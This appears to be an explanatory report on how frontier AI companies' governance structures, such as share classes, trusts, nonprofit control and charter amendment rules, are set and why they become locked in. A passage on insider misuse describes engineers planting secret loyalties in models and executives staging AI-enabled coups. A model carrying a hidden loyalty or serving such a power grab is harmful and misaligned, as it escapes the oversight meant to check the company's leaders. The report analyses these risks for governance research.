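# How the Governance Structures of Frontier AI Companies Are Set and Why They Are Hard to Change

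## What a company's governance structure decides

A handful of "frontier" companies build the most capable AI systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google through its DeepMind laboratory, Meta, and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Each is a business corporation or part of one, so corporate law settles who is in charge. A company's governance structure is the legal arrangement that determines who chooses its directors, who can remove its chief executive and who can change the rules. A nonprofit picks OpenAI's board, and a trust with no financial stake in the company picks most of Anthropic's. At Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent, Alphabet, one or two founders have the deciding votes.

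### From shareholders to the chief executive

Many large US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, incorporate in Delaware, whose corporation statute sets out the standard chain of authority, with shareholders at the top. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect directors every year, and each share carries one vote unless the company's charter gives it more or fewer. By default, the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority, so an unopposed nominee can be elected with a single vote. If a company skips the election, any shareholder or director can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order one.

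A company's board of directors runs the company or supervises the people who do. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* leaves the choice of officers to the bylaws and the board, so in practice the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Shareholders ordinarily have no vote on this, so to get a different chief executive they must first change the board. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove directors at any time, with or without cause, but two exceptions matter for AI companies. If directors serve staggered terms, so that only some seats come up for election each year, shareholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. When one class of shares elects a director, only the holders of that class can remove that director without cause.

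Between elections, the courts mostly leave boards alone. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the courts as deferring to directors who meet those duties.

A company can also change the chain itself. In most founder-controlled companies, the board can at least formally remove the chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX, which is a Texas corporation and therefore not subject to Delaware's statute, is the extreme case. Only the holders of its Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and Musk controls those votes. Before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which overseers of investment funds complained that he could lose the job only if he voted for his own removal.

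### Charter, bylaws and share classes

The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is a company's highest internal document. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation* requires it to state the company's purpose and, if there is more than one class of stock, the powers of each. It may also limit what directors or shareholders can do, or demand a larger vote than the statute does for a given decision. Bylaws cover the daily machinery, such as meetings and officers, and may not contradict the charter. Shareholders can always amend the bylaws, and the board can too if the charter allows it. Charter amendments take more, on terms that vary between companies. (OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, the "OpenAI Charter", is a different kind of document and not a charter in this sense.)

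Much of the Delaware statute consists of defaults that apply only where the charter has no provision on the matter. Whoever drafts the charter therefore has a lot of freedom, mostly in setting up share classes, which are groups of shares with the same rights. A charter can use a share class to shift control in two ways.

A founder can control a company with a minority of its shares if those shares carry extra votes. Suppose the founder's shares carry *k* votes each and everyone else's carry one. If the founder owns a fraction *s* of all shares, the founder's part of the vote is *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*), which exceeds one half when *s* exceeds 1 / (*k* + 1). At the common ratio of ten votes to one, the threshold is one eleventh, so a founder with slightly more than 9% of the company outvotes everyone else combined. Musk is well past that threshold at SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total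 Control of SpaceX IPO* reported that he held 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares before the listing, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his resulting share of all votes at 85.1%.

The other way is to reserve board seats for a class of shares. The number of shares then hardly matters, because only holders of that class vote on those seats. Anthropic's trust holds one share, of a class called T, and with it elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal reported on the company's first day of trading in November 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, that share carries no economic rights and generally no vote on anything else. The trust also cannot use it to dismiss the chief executive; the directors would have to do that.

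### Purposes other than profit

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit, for instance, concerns the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

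The public cannot enforce this duty to balance interests. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, the public benefit provisions give directors no duty to any person merely because that person has an interest in the benefit or in the company's conduct. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For companies this large, the threshold is far lower once they are listed. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion when the company reorganised in October 2025, which puts 2% of the then unlisted company at roughly $10 billion. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,000 shares would meet the $2 million threshold.

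So a stock market listing allows many more people to sue, all of them investors. An investor who thinks the company spends too much on safety has the same right to sue as one who thinks it spends too little. Either would find it hard to win, because a director meets the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. On its own, PBC status mainly allows directors to put something ahead of profit. Whether they do so depends on who they are and who can replace them, which is why both companies have added a body above the board.

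A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Nonprofits have no shareholders, so when one appoints a company's directors, final authority rests with a board that has a charitable mission. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, though it owns only about a quarter of the equity. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that has followed the reorganisation, says the Foundation alone can appoint directors but shares the power to dismiss them. Nonprofit control also adds public enforcement, because state attorneys general supervise charities. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let the reorganisation proceed. The group thinks the most important is the requirement that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters.

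Anthropic uses a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, the trustees manage property for named beneficiaries, who can take them to court if they do it badly. A purpose trust serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to enforce it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The three wrote as the company's outside counsel on the design. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the sitting trustees appoint their successors. The trust's purpose mentions humanity, but humanity has no standing to sue, and no public official has the role that the attorneys general have at OpenAI.

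Stock exchanges add their own rules but waive many of them for companies with a dominant voter. Nasdaq (2009) defined a "controlled company" as one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors. Such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or an independent pay committee, according to a handbook by the law firm Perkins Coie, but its independent directors must still meet on their own. SpaceX qualifies because of Musk's votes, while Anthropic qualifies because of its trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations.

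### Insiders, lock-in and the claim to test

Insider misuse is the use of a company's AI systems by its own leaders or staff to gain illegitimate power. An engineer might plant a secret loyalty in a model, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person, or a chief executive might order someone to do it. The gravest form is an AI-enabled coup. Managers and security teams can deal with an engineer, but they work for the chief executive. If the chief executive is responsible, only the people above him or her have the authority inside the company to step in.

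Whether those people can be the right ones depends partly on lock-in. A governance arrangement is locked in when it stays in force because some people want to change it but the only people with the power to do so are unwilling. If everyone is content with an arrangement, it is stable but not locked in. At SpaceX, critics of Musk's voting control lack the votes to end it, and Musk, who has the votes, has little reason to. Lock-in is not bad in itself. A trust that investors cannot abolish when it becomes expensive would also be locked in, as its designers intend.

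A locked decision right is also different from a policy. A decision right is a legal power to make, block or reverse a particular decision. The Class T share carries one, and neither Anthropic's chief executive nor its board can cancel it alone, because it is in the charter. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Delaware law lets a board create committees by its own resolution, and a board that has created one that way can ordinarily dissolve it. Published safety commitments are weaker still if management wrote them and can revise them. The distinction depends on whose consent a change requires, so a rule is a policy if the person it restrains can rewrite it. Policies can still do some good, since breaking a public promise has consequences, but they are least dependable for restraining a company's top leaders.

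The claim to test is that a governance structure is easiest to shape at a company's founding, becomes harder to change afterwards, and therefore determines how much anyone can later do about insiders. This claim has three parts. The first is that early choices are open because few people yet hold rights that a new charter would disturb. The second is that these choices persist because investors, employees and founders come to hold interests in the existing terms. The third is that they constrain insiders, because whoever holds formal power over the board can in practice stop a chief executive who misuses the company's AI.

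Each can fail without the others. The founding moment may be less open than it looks, because if the founder wants control and the investors want the founder, nobody argues for a different structure. The dates alone give reason to doubt that structures persist. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganised it in 2025. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and, according to its description of the trust, created the Class T stock only at the close of its Series C, a later funding round. These changes might mean that structures remain easy to change, or only that they take longer than expected to become fixed. Constraint can fail because a board with full legal power to dismiss a chief executive may lack the information to know that it should, or the staff support to make the dismissal last.

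If a company's governance structure is easy to rewrite, a bad initial structure does less harm, but a good one also protects less. If formal power does not constrain insiders, a better charter will not help much no matter when someone writes it, and the effort should go elsewhere.

### Who elects the board majority in December 2026

Meta and Alphabet use supervoting shares but reserve no board seats for the holders of those shares. SpaceX does both. Musk can fill most of its board for as long as he holds a majority of the Class B votes, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before its June listing.

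| Company | Who elects the board majority | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all directors | Special voting and governance rights that only the Foundation holds, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of seven directors | One Class T share, as The Tech Portal reported at the listing |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Supervoting Class B shares |
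| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Supervoting Class B shares |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | Class B shares, whose holders elect most of the board under the prospectus of SpaceX |

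## Why early governance choices become hard to change

Path dependence means that today's arrangement depends on earlier choices, even when the reasons for those choices have gone. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why some technologies win. Political scientists then applied it to institutions, and the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Mark Roe applied it to companies in 1999. These accounts differ about whether an old arrangement lasts because switching is expensive or because someone can veto the change. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change a company's governance, because money can cover the cost of switching, but a person with a veto has to agree, leave or lose the veto.

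### Increasing returns

A process has increasing returns when each step along a path makes another step along it more attractive. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with a second ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls eventually settles somewhere between almost none and almost all, depending largely on the early draws. The first draw moves the share of red from one half to either one third or two thirds, but once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a draw moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

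With stronger feedback, one colour takes over. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, cites a theorem by the economist Brian Arthur and two colleagues that if returns increase without limit, the share of one colour approaches 100% with probability one, though nobody can predict which colour. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studied competition between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. He showed that supply and demand are not enough to predict the winner, that small early events can decide it, and that ordinary policy measures may fail to change the result. The result can also be worse than the alternative even if everyone chose rationally.

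David's example is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. QWERTY came out of attempts to stop an early machine's typebars from jamming, and probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Engineers soon found other ways to avoid jams, but by then typists were learning to touch-type on QWERTY. Every employer who bought a QWERTY machine gave typists another reason to learn the layout, and the system became cheaper per user as it spread. Because typists could not easily retrain and manufacturers could rearrange their keys at little cost, the manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

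Researchers disagree about whether keeping QWERTY was a mistake. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. But Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. An old governance structure may likewise have survived because it works well.

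Arthur traced increasing returns to four conditions, and Pierson argues that institutions often meet them. A company's governance structure plausibly meets all four. It is expensive to set up, mostly because of lawyers' time and negotiation. Directors and staff learn how to work within it. Other arrangements come to depend on it, such as financing agreements that refer to a particular class of shares. Investors and employees also join partly because of who they expect to be in control, so a change would upset people who have already committed.

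Still, this theory fits companies imperfectly. QWERTY lasts without anyone defending it, whereas one man at SpaceX can keep his voting control by refusing to give it up. Pierson thinks increasing returns are harder to reverse in politics than in business, partly because a firm's owners can usually remake it as they choose. He is answering the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who hold that avoidable mistakes seldom last in markets because investors can profit by backing the better option. Pierson grants that this argument has some force for products but thinks it has little for institutions, because nobody can patent an institution or collect all the gains from building one. People in politics also often make rules hard to overturn on purpose. They expect their opponents to hold power one day, and they accept limits on themselves to limit those opponents.

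In this respect, Anthropic and OpenAI look more like governments than ordinary firms. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit parent stop shareholders from remaking the company as they please, and the people who set up these arrangements also gave up some of their own freedom to change it. Meta and SpaceX are closer to Pierson's picture of a firm. Their founders have the votes to change a great deal, so explaining why their governance lasts means explaining why the founders would not want to change it.

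### When a controller blocks a good reform

*A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance* (Bebchuk and Roe, 1999) offers two explanations for why corporate ownership still differed between countries after decades of shared markets. Most large American companies had scattered shareholders, while 85% of the largest German ones had a shareholder with at least a quarter of the votes. The existing pattern of ownership can directly shape later ownership, which Bebchuk and Roe call structure-driven path dependence, or it can shape the law, which then shapes ownership, which they call rule-driven path dependence.

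An early ownership structure can persist without any conflict over it. A company that has fitted its executive pay, board and debts to one structure may do best to keep it, even if a new company would choose another. A structure can also persist because a controller blocks a change that would benefit everyone else but leave the controller worse off.

Suppose a controller owns a fraction *a* of a company. The controller also enjoys private benefits worth *B*, meaning things that come with control and that other shareholders do not get, such as prestige or favourable deals. A reform would end those benefits and raise the total value of the shares by *G*. For all the shareholders together, the reform is worth making if *G* is greater than *B*. The controller, however, receives only *a* × *G* of the gain and bears the whole loss, and so blocks the reform if *a* × *G* is less than *B*. A controller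 therefore blocks a worthwhile reform whenever

*B* < *G* < *B* / *a*.

A reform might add $10 billion to a company's value but cost the controller $1 billion in private benefits, for a net gain of $9 billion. A controller with 2% of the shares would gain $200 million and lose $1 billion, so they would reject the reform unless it added more than $50 billion. A controller with 10% would break even, and one with 20% would gain $2 billion and agree.

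Supervoting shares make this problem worse because they let a founder control a company while owning little of it. At ten votes a share, a founder needs just over one eleventh of the equity for control. A founder with that stake would block any reform whose gain was less than about eleven times the private benefits at risk.

Bebchuk and Roe use an example in which the controller owns half of the company. Each ordinary share is worth $0.80, so all 100 shares are worth $80, and control brings her another $20. Her half therefore gives her $60 and the other half is worth $40. If she sold her block to scattered investors, the shares would be worth $110 in total. She would receive $55 and lose $5, while the other shareholders would gain $15. She refuses, and she would go on refusing until the reformed company was worth more than $120. (A footnote in the working paper states the general condition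 with a fraction upside down. It gives the right answer here only because she owns exactly half.)

The other shareholders could pay the founder perhaps $10 to agree, and everyone would be better off, but each of them would rather let the others pay. She can't easily buy them out first either, because anyone who refuses to sell at $0.80 would own a share worth $1.10 after the reform. These obstacles are smaller in a private company with a few large investors, who can bargain with the founder directly. They grow when the company lists and its shares spread among thousands of holders, which is one reason to expect change to become harder with time.

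Competition does not necessarily remove a bad structure. Bebchuk and Roe point out that a company can lose 10% of its potential value and still sell good products, and that many established companies finance themselves from their own profits, so investors have little leverage over them. A frontier AI company that depends on repeated rounds of outside funding is more exposed to investor pressure. If investors make a reform a condition of funding, the controller may lose more by refusing it than by accepting it.

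The blocking condition also assumes that the gain from a reform goes to shareholders. A reform that makes insider misuse less likely mainly protects people who own no shares. If the reform adds nothing to the company's value, *a* × *G* is zero however large the stake, and even someone who owned the entire company would have a financial reason to refuse. A founder's large stake therefore gives fellow shareholders some protection, but gives the public much less.

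Anthropic's trustees by design have no financial stake in the company, so a rise in the share price could not compensate them for giving up powers they value. This does not ensure that they value the right things. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it would receive roughly $2.5 billion of a $10 billion gain, which it could spend on its charitable work. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, it therefore has a financial reason to listen to investors.

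How much this explains depends on the size of the private benefits, *B*, which are hard to observe in any company. Bebchuk and Roe's numbers are only illustrative. For a founder who believes that whoever controls advanced AI will shape the future, these benefits may be very large and may have little to do with money.

Controllers can also influence the law. Bebchuk and Roe describe how the managers of American companies with scattered shareholders used company resources to lobby for rules against hostile takeovers. Those rules help keep ownership scattered and managers in their jobs, which leaves the managers well placed to defend the rules later. In countries where most companies have a controlling shareholder, the controllers similarly have an interest in laws that let them take private benefits. Pierson describes a similar process in politics, where people with authority change the rules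 to get more of it, and a small initial advantage can become large.

This argument works less well for a single American company than for a country, because the company can change the corporate law that governs it by reincorporating in another state. But the move must be approved, and at a company with a dominant voter, usually only the person already in control can get that approval.

### Habits that no rule requires

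Another explanation for persistence is what sociologists call imprinting. Arthur Stinchcombe observed in 1965 that organisations often keep features typical of the period in which their kind first appeared, long after that period has ended. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the later research in 2013 and described imprinting as a process in which an organisation is unusually open to influence for a short time, takes on features of its surroundings, and keeps them after the surroundings have changed. In their account, these sensitive periods can also occur after founding.

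Early choices in a company persist through ordinary things like hiring. The first employees recruit people who resemble them, and newcomers learn which behaviour earns respect. People outside the company also form expectations of it, which affect whether they apply for jobs there. A laboratory that recruited its first staff by promising caution may keep attracting cautious people for years, even if nothing in its charter requires it.

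Habits imprinted early in a company's life end differently from legal terms. The people with the power to amend a charter can remove a term from it, perhaps in a single afternoon. Nobody can repeal a habit that way, so some of the company's old habits may survive a complete rewriting of its charter. But nobody can enforce a habit in court, and it can disappear while every legal term stays the same, for instance if the people who had it leave. Employees who are used to questioning strange orders provide some protection against a chief executive who wants to misuse the company's AI, but a chief executive who controls hiring and promotion can weaken that habit without asking the board or the shareholders.

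The evidence does not always show whether old governance arrangements persist because of habit or because someone blocks change. Bebchuk and Roe cite research by Stacey Kole and Kenneth Lehn on American airlines after deregulation, when the industry needed smaller boards, more incentive pay and more concentrated ownership. New airlines had these from the start, while established ones adapted slowly and had not finished after twenty years. The established airlines may have been unable to unlearn their routines, or managers who benefited from the old arrangements may have resisted. If the old pattern also persisted at airlines that replaced their managers, habit would be the better explanation.

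### Critical junctures

If early choices have lasting effects, it should be possible to identify the periods when people made them. Political scientists call such periods critical junctures. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) describes them as relatively short periods in which economic, cultural and organisational constraints on political action loosen considerably. Powerful people then have more options, and their choices may have much larger consequences.

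On this account, a period counts as a critical juncture only if constraints were looser than before and after, and those involved had more than one plausible option. The period must also have been brief compared with the stability that followed, and the choice must have helped to produce that stability. To check these conditions, Capoccia and Kelemen recommend process tracing and counterfactual analysis. Process tracing means reconstructing, step by step, who decided what and why. Counterfactual analysis means considering what would probably have happened if they had decided differently.

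A company's founding is not automatically a point at which its governance structure was open to choice. It does not count if the founder and every serious investor accepted the same structure from the start. The case for counting it is stronger if the lawyers drafted two structures and an investor with real bargaining power preferred the one that was rejected. A later funding round or leadership crisis can also count if it reopens options that had been closed.

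A common objection is that people recognise critical junctures only afterwards. The definition that Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier used in their study of Latin America is open to this objection because it includes the hypothesis that the period leaves a distinct legacy, which nobody can observe in advance. Researchers may then look back from a stable institution, find the last big change and call it critical. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* adds that the label's meaning is often unclear because the literature lacks a theory of causality.

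Capoccia and Kelemen's emphasis on open choices answers part of the objection. People at the time can often see that several outcomes are possible, and documents can later show that they were, but nobody can know yet whether the choice will last. Anthropic created its Class T stock only a few years ago, so researchers can investigate how open that decision was, but it is too early to know whether it was critical.

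Looking for dramatic moments can also lead us to overlook important events that seem ordinary. In the urn, the draws that matter most look like all the others. Pierson argues that in politics, too, a small event at the right time can have large effects. In a company, a lawyer's wording of a share class might matter more than a founding dispute that everyone remembers.

### Change that leaves the rules in place

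In a 2010 essay, the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argued that institutions often change gradually, sometimes with little or no alteration to the existing rules, whereas all the theories discussed so far expect an arrangement to stay much the same until something breaks it. In one form of gradual change, which they called layering, people add new rules beside the old ones, and the additions change how the whole arrangement works. A company might keep its original class of shares and create another with different rights. In drift, the rules stay the same while circumstances change, so their effect changes. A board's right to dismiss the chief executive might be a strong check in a company of fifty people but a weak one after the company has come to depend on that executive's relations with investors and governments. In conversion, people put existing rules to a new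 use, as when executives treat a committee meant to question product launches as a place to get them approved.

Mahoney and Thelen related these forms to how easily defenders of the existing rules can veto a change and how much discretion people have in applying the rules. Strong vetoes make it difficult to replace the rules outright, so opponents tend to add new rules if discretion is low, or let the old ones drift if it is high. Conversion is more likely where vetoes are weak and discretion is high.

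If they are right, a charter's effects can change even when its text is locked in. A strong veto over amendments may even encourage people to make changes in ways the veto does not cover. The powers of a board or a trust seem particularly open to drift, because the holders must judge when to ask questions and when to act, and they can do less each year without breaking a rule. OpenAI's nonprofit control may be an example. The number of years a founding term survives on paper can therefore overstate how long the original arrangement lasted in practice.

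### Telling lock-in from agreement

Besides lock-in and agreement, a third reason a governance structure may stay unchanged is path dependence without lock-in, where everyone regrets an old choice but nobody thinks undoing it is worth the trouble.

The clearest sign of lock-in is a failed attempt at reform, such as a proposal that most outside shareholders support and the controller votes down. A lack of attempts is much less informative because, as Pierson notes, people with overwhelming power often don't need to use it openly, since everyone else expects to lose and doesn't try. If investors have to compensate a founder for giving up special votes, that is also a sign of lock-in, because the founder was unwilling to give them up for free.

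Comparing older companies with new ones can help show why the older ones keep their structures. In Bebchuk and Roe's example, the controller refuses to sell her block, but she would have chosen scattered ownership if she still owned the whole company and were only now taking it public. If founders starting today, under the same law and in the same market, choose different structures from those that older companies keep, the older companies are probably stuck with theirs. If old and new companies look alike, agreement is a more likely explanation, though the new ones may only be copying what investors and lawyers already know.

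What happens after a founder loses their veto can also show whether the structure was locked in. The founder may die or sell their shares, or a sunset clause may end their extra votes. If the company soon adopts a reform the founder had resisted, the old structure was locked in. If the new majority keeps the structure, they probably agree with it or are so used to it that they no longer consider alternatives. The trust at Anthropic has no founder who will eventually leave, because the trustees choose their own successors. The most informative event there would be a dispute in which investors wanted to end the trust's powers and the trustees refused.

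## The rules for amending charters, share classes and trusts

If investors wanted to end a trust's powers and the trustees refused, the outcome would depend on whose consent the change required. For a Delaware company, the statute and the charter together set that requirement, which differs for each kind of change. Some changes need only one signature, while others need the consent of the board, most of the shareholders and the people who would lose from the change.

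### Amending the charter

Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, a majority of a company's directors can amend its charter in any lawful way until the company receives its first payment for stock. After that, for almost every amendment, the board must adopt a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable, and the shareholders must then approve it. Approval takes a majority of all outstanding votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If holders of 20% of the votes don't take part, more than 62.5% of the remaining votes must be in favour.

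Shareholders can't propose a charter amendment themselves. Even holders of 90% of the votes would first have to replace a board that refused to propose their amendment. The board's resolution proposing an amendment may also let the board abandon it after the shareholders have approved it. Whoever elects most of the directors therefore has an indirect veto over charter amendments, as long as those directors do what their electors want. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation both have this veto.

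A class of shares gets a separate vote if an amendment would change its powers, preferences or special rights for the worse. The Delaware Code allows a charter to take away shareholders' votes on anything except such an amendment. When a class consists of a single share, as Anthropic's Class T does, its holder can block the amendment alone. This protection covers only the rights of the class. Changing the company's purpose would not affect the trust's right to elect directors, so by default the trust would have no separate vote on that change.

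The charter fixes the powers of a trust's share, but a separate trust agreement sets how trustees take and leave office, and that agreement has its own terms for amendment. If those terms are loose, someone can change who holds the share's powers without changing the powers themselves.

A charter may require a larger vote than the statute does, from all shareholders, from one class or from the directors. The clause that sets this requirement can then be altered or repealed only by the same larger vote. Otherwise, a bare majority could delete an 80% requirement and then do what it had prevented. The statute does not require the larger vote to adopt such a clause, so the board and shareholders with 51% of the votes can add an 80% requirement that holders of 79% cannot later remove. The law itself therefore creates lock-in here, and this can happen at any time in a company's life.

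The legislature can also change how hard a charter is to amend, at least where that depends on a statutory default. A listed company can usually change the number of shares it may issue if more votes favour the change than oppose it, unless its charter expressly requires more. Some charters contain a clause that lets a majority of the stock change this number without a class vote. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 353*, in force since 1 August 2026, provides that such a clause does not by itself count as an express requirement for a larger vote. A company that relied on the clause to make new shares hard to authorise now has weaker protection than it may have thought.

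### Replacing directors

Replacing directors is usually much faster than amending the charter, because shareholders can do it on their own initiative and, unless the charter forbids it, by written consent. Written consent lets holders of enough votes to pass a decision at a meeting sign a document instead, without advance notice. They have 60 days to collect the signatures after delivering the first one, and the company must promptly tell the other shareholders about the decision. A founder with most of the votes, or a trust with the only share in its class, can replace the directors it elects with one signature.

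Directors of a Delaware corporation cannot remove a fellow director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which the Court of Chancery confirmed this rule and struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk the board. So if a board fires a chief executive who is also a director, that person keeps the board seat until the shareholders who fill it remove or replace them.

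The Court of Chancery can also remove a director, and no share class can veto its decision. The company, or any shareholder on its behalf, can apply for removal if the director has been convicted of a felony connected with their duties or a court has already found that they breached their duty of loyalty. The Court of Chancery must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm to the company. In a case of insider misuse, removal would probably come too late, since the first judgment could take years. Even after a removal, a founder with a majority of the votes could elect an ally to the empty seat.

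The size of the board matters as much as the right to fill seats. The bylaws set the size unless the charter does, and shareholders can amend the bylaws without the board's approval. Suppose a charter gives a trust the right to elect four directors but leaves the total to the bylaws, which provide for seven. The other shareholders could add two seats and fill them, so the trust would elect only four of nine directors. A charter that fixes the total, or reserves "a majority" of the seats for the trust, prevents this. The Delaware Code also lets a charter give some directors more votes than others, so counting seats doesn't always show who controls a board.

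### Becoming a PBC, and ceasing to be one

Delaware's old section 363 required the approval of two-thirds of a company's outstanding stock to adopt or abandon PBC status, whether by charter amendment or merger, according to JD Supra's *2020 Delaware General Corporation Law*. The state repealed this requirement on 16 July 2020, with immediate effect, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). It also ended the right of shareholders who objected to such a change to have a court value their shares and to receive that price in cash. Either change now requires the approval of a majority of the outstanding shares (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020).

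The 2020 reform lowered the vote needed to adopt PBC status, which the title of Potter Anderson's note stresses, and lowered the vote needed to leave it by the same amount. Before the reform, leaving took a two-thirds vote, so a shareholder with slightly more than a third of the votes could block it alone. Blocking it now takes half the votes. Anthropic and OpenAI Group both became PBCs after the reform, so the two-thirds rule never protected the PBC status of either company.

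PBC status alone does not bind a company for long, because the board and a majority of shareholders can remove the duty to balance profit against other interests. xAI, then a Nevada company, gave up its PBC status in 2024. The status is harder to drop if the charter requires a larger vote, or if a trust or nonprofit controls the board, which would have to propose the change.

### Ways around a locked clause

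A merger can remove a clause that nobody could have amended directly. Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, a merger agreement may rewrite the surviving company's whole charter. The board must approve the agreement and so must a majority of the outstanding votes, but the section on mergers has no general class vote like the one for amendments. The other company can be an empty shell that the first one created for the purpose. To prevent this, a charter can require the consent of the protected class for any change to its rights, "whether by amendment, merger or otherwise". (A company can also put a new holding company above itself without any shareholder vote, but the new parent's charter must be identical apart from formalities, so this doesn't get rid of a clause.)

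A company can also leave Delaware by converting into a corporation of another state, such as Nevada or Texas, if its board and the holders of a majority of its outstanding shares approve. It remains the same legal person, with the same property and debts, but it gets a new charter and is governed by the new state's corporate law. Some rules on control differ. Nevada, for example, requires two-thirds of the voting power to remove a director, while Delaware requires a majority.

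If a company was a Delaware corporation before August 2022, any charter clause that restricts mergers also applies to conversions, unless the charter provides otherwise. A company incorporated later needs a clause that mentions conversions. Anthropic dates from 2021, so the first rule applies to it.

New shares can change the result of a vote without changing the threshold. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* allows a charter to authorise the board to create new series of shares and decide how many votes they carry. The company then files the board's resolution, which amends the charter without a shareholder vote. Suppose opponents hold 30% of the votes and can block a change that needs 75%. If the board sells a friendly investor new shares that increase the total votes by a quarter, the opponents hold 30/125, or 24%, and can no longer block the change. New shares would not dilute a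 right to elect particular directors, so a trust that elects four directors would still elect four. Directors who issued shares to win a vote would also risk a lawsuit for breach of their duty of loyalty.

The last route is for the board to sign a contract with a shareholder, without changing the charter, in which the company promises not to do certain things without that shareholder's consent. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery invalidated much of such an agreement at the investment bank Moelis & Company. The agreement had required the board to get the founder's prior approval for a long list of decisions. The court found that this conflicted with section 141(a) of the statute, which leaves the management of a company to its board unless the charter provides otherwise.

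The legislature reversed the rule within months, for existing agreements as well as new ones, except where a lawsuit was already finished or pending by 1 August 2024. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code (*Powers*) allows a company to promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only if named people consent. *Redline Showing Revisions Against Bill Form* (2024), a marked-up draft of the bill, shows that the opening words "Notwithstanding § 141(a)" were added late. These words remove the conflict on which the court had relied. The contract still cannot contradict the charter or contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter.

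A board can therefore now grant a veto by contract, without asking the shareholders, even though the court's reasoning was that such a veto belonged in the charter. A founder could ask the company to promise not to dismiss him without his consent, and this seems to be allowed, because a charter could contain the same term. Later boards would have to keep the promise or face a breach of contract claim until the founder released them or the agreement expired.

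A board could also use the same section to strengthen oversight long after founding. A trust that holds even one share is a shareholder, so the board could sign a contract that gives it access to internal safety reports, or a veto over changes to the rules on who may modify the company's models. Investors would not have to approve the contract, so the founding charter matters less for this kind of improvement than for a change in who elects the board. But a board close to the chief executive may not want to sign such a contract.

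### Nonprofits and charitable assets

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and in Delaware a majority of all its directors can by default amend its charter. No one else votes unless the charter gives members that right. Because the same few people can propose and approve a change in one meeting, a nonprofit's own rules are easier to change than those of almost any company with outside investors.

The board has much less freedom with the assets. Under American charity law, property that a nonprofit holds for a charitable purpose must generally be used for that purpose, even if the board later adopts a different one. A court can approve another use, usually when the original purpose has become impossible or impractical. State attorneys general enforce these limits on behalf of the public. Delaware's statute also allows the attorney general to sue to stop a corporation from conducting unauthorised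 business, or to dissolve it.

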